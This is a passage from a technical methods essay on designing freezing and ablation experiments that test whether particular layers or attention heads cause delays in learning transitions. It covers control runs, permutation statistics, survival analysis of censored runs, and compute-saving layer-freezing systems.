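A researcher should choose the measurement before seeing which freeze causes the longest delay, because otherwise some measurement will probably agree with the result by chance. If six measurements each picked one of four layers at random, there would be an 82% chance that at least one picked the layer whose freezing caused the longest delay. For attention heads, the researcher has to fix the rule for choosing a head in advance, rather than the head itself, because head numbers have no shared meaning across seeds.

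*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how a promising result can weaken in a test announced beforehand. Huang removed each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn while the model copied a word from a repeated sequence. He used half of the 200 examples to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. In the test half, removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

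The chosen heads also seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, by 0.139 nats (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test, committed to in advance, with 500 examples. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), but the effect on copying remained.

### Branching from one checkpoint

Branching a frozen run and its control from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, avoids much of the variation that made Billa's results depend on the seed. The two runs can still diverge by chance, so it helps to add a few unfrozen branches with different data orders. Their transition times show how large a delay can arise without freezing.

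Branches from one checkpoint also share whatever was unusual about that checkpoint. Ten branches from one seed therefore can't replace runs from several seeds.

Varying the length of the freeze separates the effect of stopping a layer's learning from the effect of having fewer weights to train. A permanent freeze leaves the network with fewer trainable weights, which could slow any learning, while a temporary freeze makes those weights trainable again when it ends. If each extra 1,000 steps of freezing delays the transition by another 1,000 steps, the rest of the network makes no lasting progress toward the transition while the layer is frozen. If the delay grows by only 400 steps, the other layers use much of that time to make progress. Varying the step at which the freeze starts shows when the layer has learned enough for the transition to happen without training it further.

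The learning-rate schedule can exaggerate a delay. On a cosine curve that ends at zero, the learning rate is 65% of its peak after 40% of the run and 10% after 80%. If a freeze moves a transition from 40% to 80% of the run, the number of steps before it doubles, but the learning rate summed over those steps grows by only 40%. After 80% of the run, only 1.3% of the summed learning rate remains for a transition that hasn't happened yet. Keeping the learning rate constant until the step limit in every run avoids this problem. Saha and colleagues used a cosine schedule for the Alchemy puzzles, but in five of the six versions they tried, the rate never fell below 70% of its peak.

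Their model also had a separate output layer, so freezing the embedding left the output layer trainable. If a model ties these weights, the researcher should untie them before the first step of every run. Otherwise, a delay in the transition may come from freezing the output layer.

All branches should inherit the same optimizer state and clip gradients in the same way. A reset also needs a control run in which the researcher clears the layer's optimizer state but keeps its weights. Any delay in that run comes from clearing the optimizer state.

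Finally, the code has to freeze the right weights. Huang found existing code that was supposed to remove one head by zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output. The output matrix had already mixed the heads by then, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. Its estimates of the heads' importance had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the top five heads had none in common. Masking the wrong dimension of the output matrix would cause a similar error in a freezing test. Huang's corrected code checks before each experiment that the intervention changes only the intended slice. For a freeze, the equivalent check is to take one training step and confirm which weights moved.

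### Controls that match the damage

Disabling any large part of a network does some harm, whether or not that part has a special role. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in fully trained language models. They used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and MLP affected the answer, and selected the components that ranked highly in nearly every example of a task. They removed this supposed circuit. As a control, they separately removed the same number of heads and MLPs at random from the rest of the model.

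In OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.2 billion weights, removing the circuit and removing random components both lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 58% to about 25%. Li and Subramani conclude that the circuit was not necessary for this task. But guessing among four answers also gives 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall further, and the test could have missed a real difference. On questions about the colors of objects, removing the circuit lowered accuracy from about 95% to 0%, while removing random components lowered it to 30%. The circuit did matter there, but without the random control, a researcher would have attributed the full 95-point drop to the circuit, even though removing random components caused a 65-point drop.

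A part can also fail this test because everything depends on it. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the circuit for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, but removing the circuits for the other tasks lowered it by the same amount on average. Researchers can check for such general damage in a freezing test by also measuring when the model learns an ability that should not depend on the flagged layer. They should track that ability with a graded score such as log-probability, because accuracy can stay at zero. GPT-2 small, for example, got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right even before a head was removed.

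A test needs more than one random control. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose five heads in OLMo 1B that seemed to suppress the wrong name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points. Removing the first random set of five heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the chosen heads look far more important than random ones. Over ten random sets, however, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average.

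One test removed attention heads from OLMoE 1B-7B and measured how well it continued ordered sequences such as the days of the week. Removing the five chosen heads lowered the score by 2 points, but the control, which removed five random heads from the same layers, lowered it by 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. A spread that wide suggests that a few of the random sets did severe damage and most did almost none. Xu notes that such controls are especially unreliable in the first two layers, where any head may be essential for processing the input.

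Matching the number and position of heads therefore doesn't guarantee equal damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, matched the damage itself. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the work of writing the correct name, but removing all three lowers its margin over the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads take over. Earlier research had identified eight of these backups. To find them again, Gong and colleagues scored each of the other 141 heads by

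growth = (effect of removing the head once the three are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model).

The score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. Any equally severe disturbance might have produced this result, so the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the original three in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the model's output. When they removed one of these sets instead, the score ranked a known backup higher only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The takeover was a response to losing those three heads in particular.

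The same approach works for a reset. Its damage shows immediately, so the researcher can choose control layers whose reset raises the loss by about as much. A freeze doesn't immediately change the function the network computes, so the researcher can instead estimate its severity from the layer's share of the expected fall in loss. In the invented four-layer example, the flagged layer 2 accounted for 16% of the expected fall at step 10,000 and layer 3 for 28%. If freezing layer 3 delays the transition less than freezing layer 2 does, general damage is an unlikely explanation for the longer delay.

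This kind of matching fails if a layer is flagged for having the largest gradient, because no other layer's gradient is as large. The researcher could freeze several unflagged layers together to reach the same share, though this removes more capacity from the control. For grokking, the control should also match the length of the frozen weight vector, since the total size of the weights can affect when grokking happens.

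A similar subtraction between the frozen run and the control run could help detect relocation. The comparison should use checkpoints with the same accuracy rather than the same step. Otherwise, heads in a delayed run will look weak only because the run is behind. For GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues' method needs two evaluations for each of the 141 heads plus two shared evaluations, 284 in all, which takes little compute compared with training.

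### How many runs a test needs

A permutation test counts how many ways of relabeling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three runs with the flagged layer frozen and three with a control layer frozen can be labeled in 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/20, even if the transition comes later in every flagged-layer run than in every control run. Suppose freezing the flagged layer delays the transition by 900, 1,100 and 1,400 steps, and freezing the control layer delays it by 100, 200 and 1,000 steps. Two of the 20 labelings give a difference in means at least this large, so p is 0.10.

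Frozen and control runs that branch from the same checkpoint form a pair, and a permutation test can swap labels only within each pair. This allows fewer relabelings than unpaired runs would with the same number of seeds.

| Runs in each group | Smallest p, independent runs | Smallest p, pairs from shared checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 1/16 = 0.063 |
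| 5 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 1/32 = 0.031 |
| 8 | 1/12,870 = 0.0001 | 1/256 = 0.004 |

Pairing is usually still worthwhile because it removes much of the variation between seeds. More control layers also help. If it makes no difference which layer is frozen, then with one flagged layer and three control layers in each of three seeds, the chance that the flagged layer causes the longest delay every time is 1/64.

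A low p-value of this kind shows that freezing this layer delays the transition more than freezing the others. It is only weak evidence that the measurement used to choose the layer is reliable, because choosing the same layer in every seed counts as just one correct prediction. Testing the measurement requires several tasks or architectures in which the critical layer differs.

If no earlier evidence points to a particular layer, a researcher who tests every layer of a 12-layer model needs a stricter significance threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 12 gives about 0.0042, which a comparison of five independent runs with five others can only just reach.

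Huang could compare the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets because removing a head from a finished model takes seconds. If k of B control sets do at least as much harm as the chosen set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so with 1,000 sets it can be as low as about 0.001. In a training experiment, each control set needs its own training run, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 control runs.

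Detecting small delays takes more runs than these minimums. If transition times vary by 20% between runs, as they did in one study of grokking, the difference between two groups of five independent runs has a standard error of about 13%. A delay of less than about 25% would then be hard to distinguish from chance. A report of "no effect" should therefore state the smallest delay the test could have detected.

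### Runs that end before the transition

If a run is censored, meaning it ends before the transition, its transition time is unknown, and so is the average for its group. The median is still known as long as more than half of the runs in the group make the transition. For example, if three of five runs make the transition at steps 12,000, 14,000 and 19,000, and the other two have not made it by step 30,000, the median is 19,000 regardless of whether or when those two would have made it.

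A survival curve estimates the share of runs that have not yet made the transition, using the information from all runs even when they stop at different times. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n whenever d of the n remaining runs make the transition. In the following invented example, one of five runs crashes at step 13,000.

| Step | Event | Runs remaining before the event | Share without a transition |
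|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Transition | 5 | 0.80 |
| 13,000 | Crash | 4 | 0.80 |
| 14,000 | Transition | 3 | 0.53 |
| 19,000 | Transition | 2 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | Step limit | 1 | 0.27 |

The curve first falls below one half at step 19,000, which is the estimated median. Dropping the crashed run would give 16,500, and counting the crash as a transition would give 14,000. The estimate of 19,000 assumes that crashes are unrelated to how close a run is to its transition. If freezing a layer makes training unstable, that assumption may be wrong, and the crashes should be reported as a separate outcome.

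Permutation tests can also handle censoring. If all runs have the same step limit, those that haven't transitioned by then can tie for last place in the ranking. If all five runs in one group fail to transition and all five in the other succeed, the p-value is 1/252, even though the full delays are unknown. If the limits differ, the log-rank test is the usual choice. It compares the number of transitions in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same survival curve.

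### What such a test costs

Computing time grew quickly in Saha and colleagues' experiments. The main Alchemy task needed 300 frozen runs, and a full run took about 35 minutes, so the upper limit was 174 hours. The longest version of the decomposition task needed 945 frozen runs, and a full run took about 42 hours, so the upper limit was 39,690 hours. The upper limit for all nine versions together was about 63,000 hours, nearly two thirds of it for that one version. The actual computing time was lower because each frozen run continued from a saved checkpoint.

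A test of a single flagged layer can be much smaller. Testing one flagged layer and three control layers at five starting times with five seeds takes 100 frozen runs, plus five ordinary ones. If the delay shrinks steadily as the freeze starts later, the researcher can use binary search to look for the end of the plasticity window, which takes at most five runs to search 20 starting times for one layer and seed. Stopping each run at its transition saves more compute, and the step limit then matters only for the slowest runs.

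### Freezing layers to save compute

Engineers also freeze layers to reduce the compute used in training, since a layer that has finished learning no longer needs gradients. Several systems choose these layers automatically, and some take a small gradient as a sign that a layer has finished learning.

He, Li and colleagues (2021) assumed in *PipeTransformer* that the layer with the smallest gradient norm converges first. At each decision, their system freezes every layer up to that one, but no more than a fixed fraction of the layers still in training. If a 12-layer model has its smallest gradient in layer 7 and the fraction is one third, the system freezes layers 1 to 4, even if their gradients are large. The system trained a vision transformer and BERT up to 2.83 times as fast without losing accuracy. This result only weakly supports the gradient rule, because much of the speedup came from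 packing the remaining layers onto fewer processors, and the cap kept early mistakes from spreading far.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) got a less favorable result in *Egeria* when they trained ResNet-56, a convolutional image classifier, from scratch. They adapted a gradient-based freezing rule from a system for fine-tuning transformers and set it to save about 20% of the training time. Accuracy was consistently about 1% lower than without freezing. Freezing groups of layers at epoch 20 or 50, without any measurement, lowered accuracy by up to nearly 2%. The gradient rule was therefore better than freezing at a fixed early epoch, but it still froze some layers too soon.

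They also compared each layer's output with that of the fully trained network. The first group of layers seemed to have settled between epochs 50 and 90, but it changed again when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, so a layer can stop changing before it has finished training. Egeria, the system they built, compares each layer's output with that of a compressed copy of the model, freezes the layer when the difference stops changing, and can unfreeze it when the learning rate falls. It trained models 19% to 43% faster without losing accuracy.

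*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) uses the Fisher information to decide when to freeze weights during fine-tuning. The Fisher information is a measure of curvature that reflects how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. The method freezes a group of weights when the distribution of these values stops changing, even if the values are large. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini warn that freezing a layer too early may suppress learning the task needs. Their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on a benchmark of image-classification tasks.

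These systems were judged by their final accuracy, so their results don't show whether freezing delayed a transition during training. A small gradient is also most misleading during a plateau, because a layer's gradient may stay small until another layer learns. Early in the training of the three-number induction head, a rule that freezes the part with the smallest gradient would freeze α, even though transplanting α removed nearly the whole wait.
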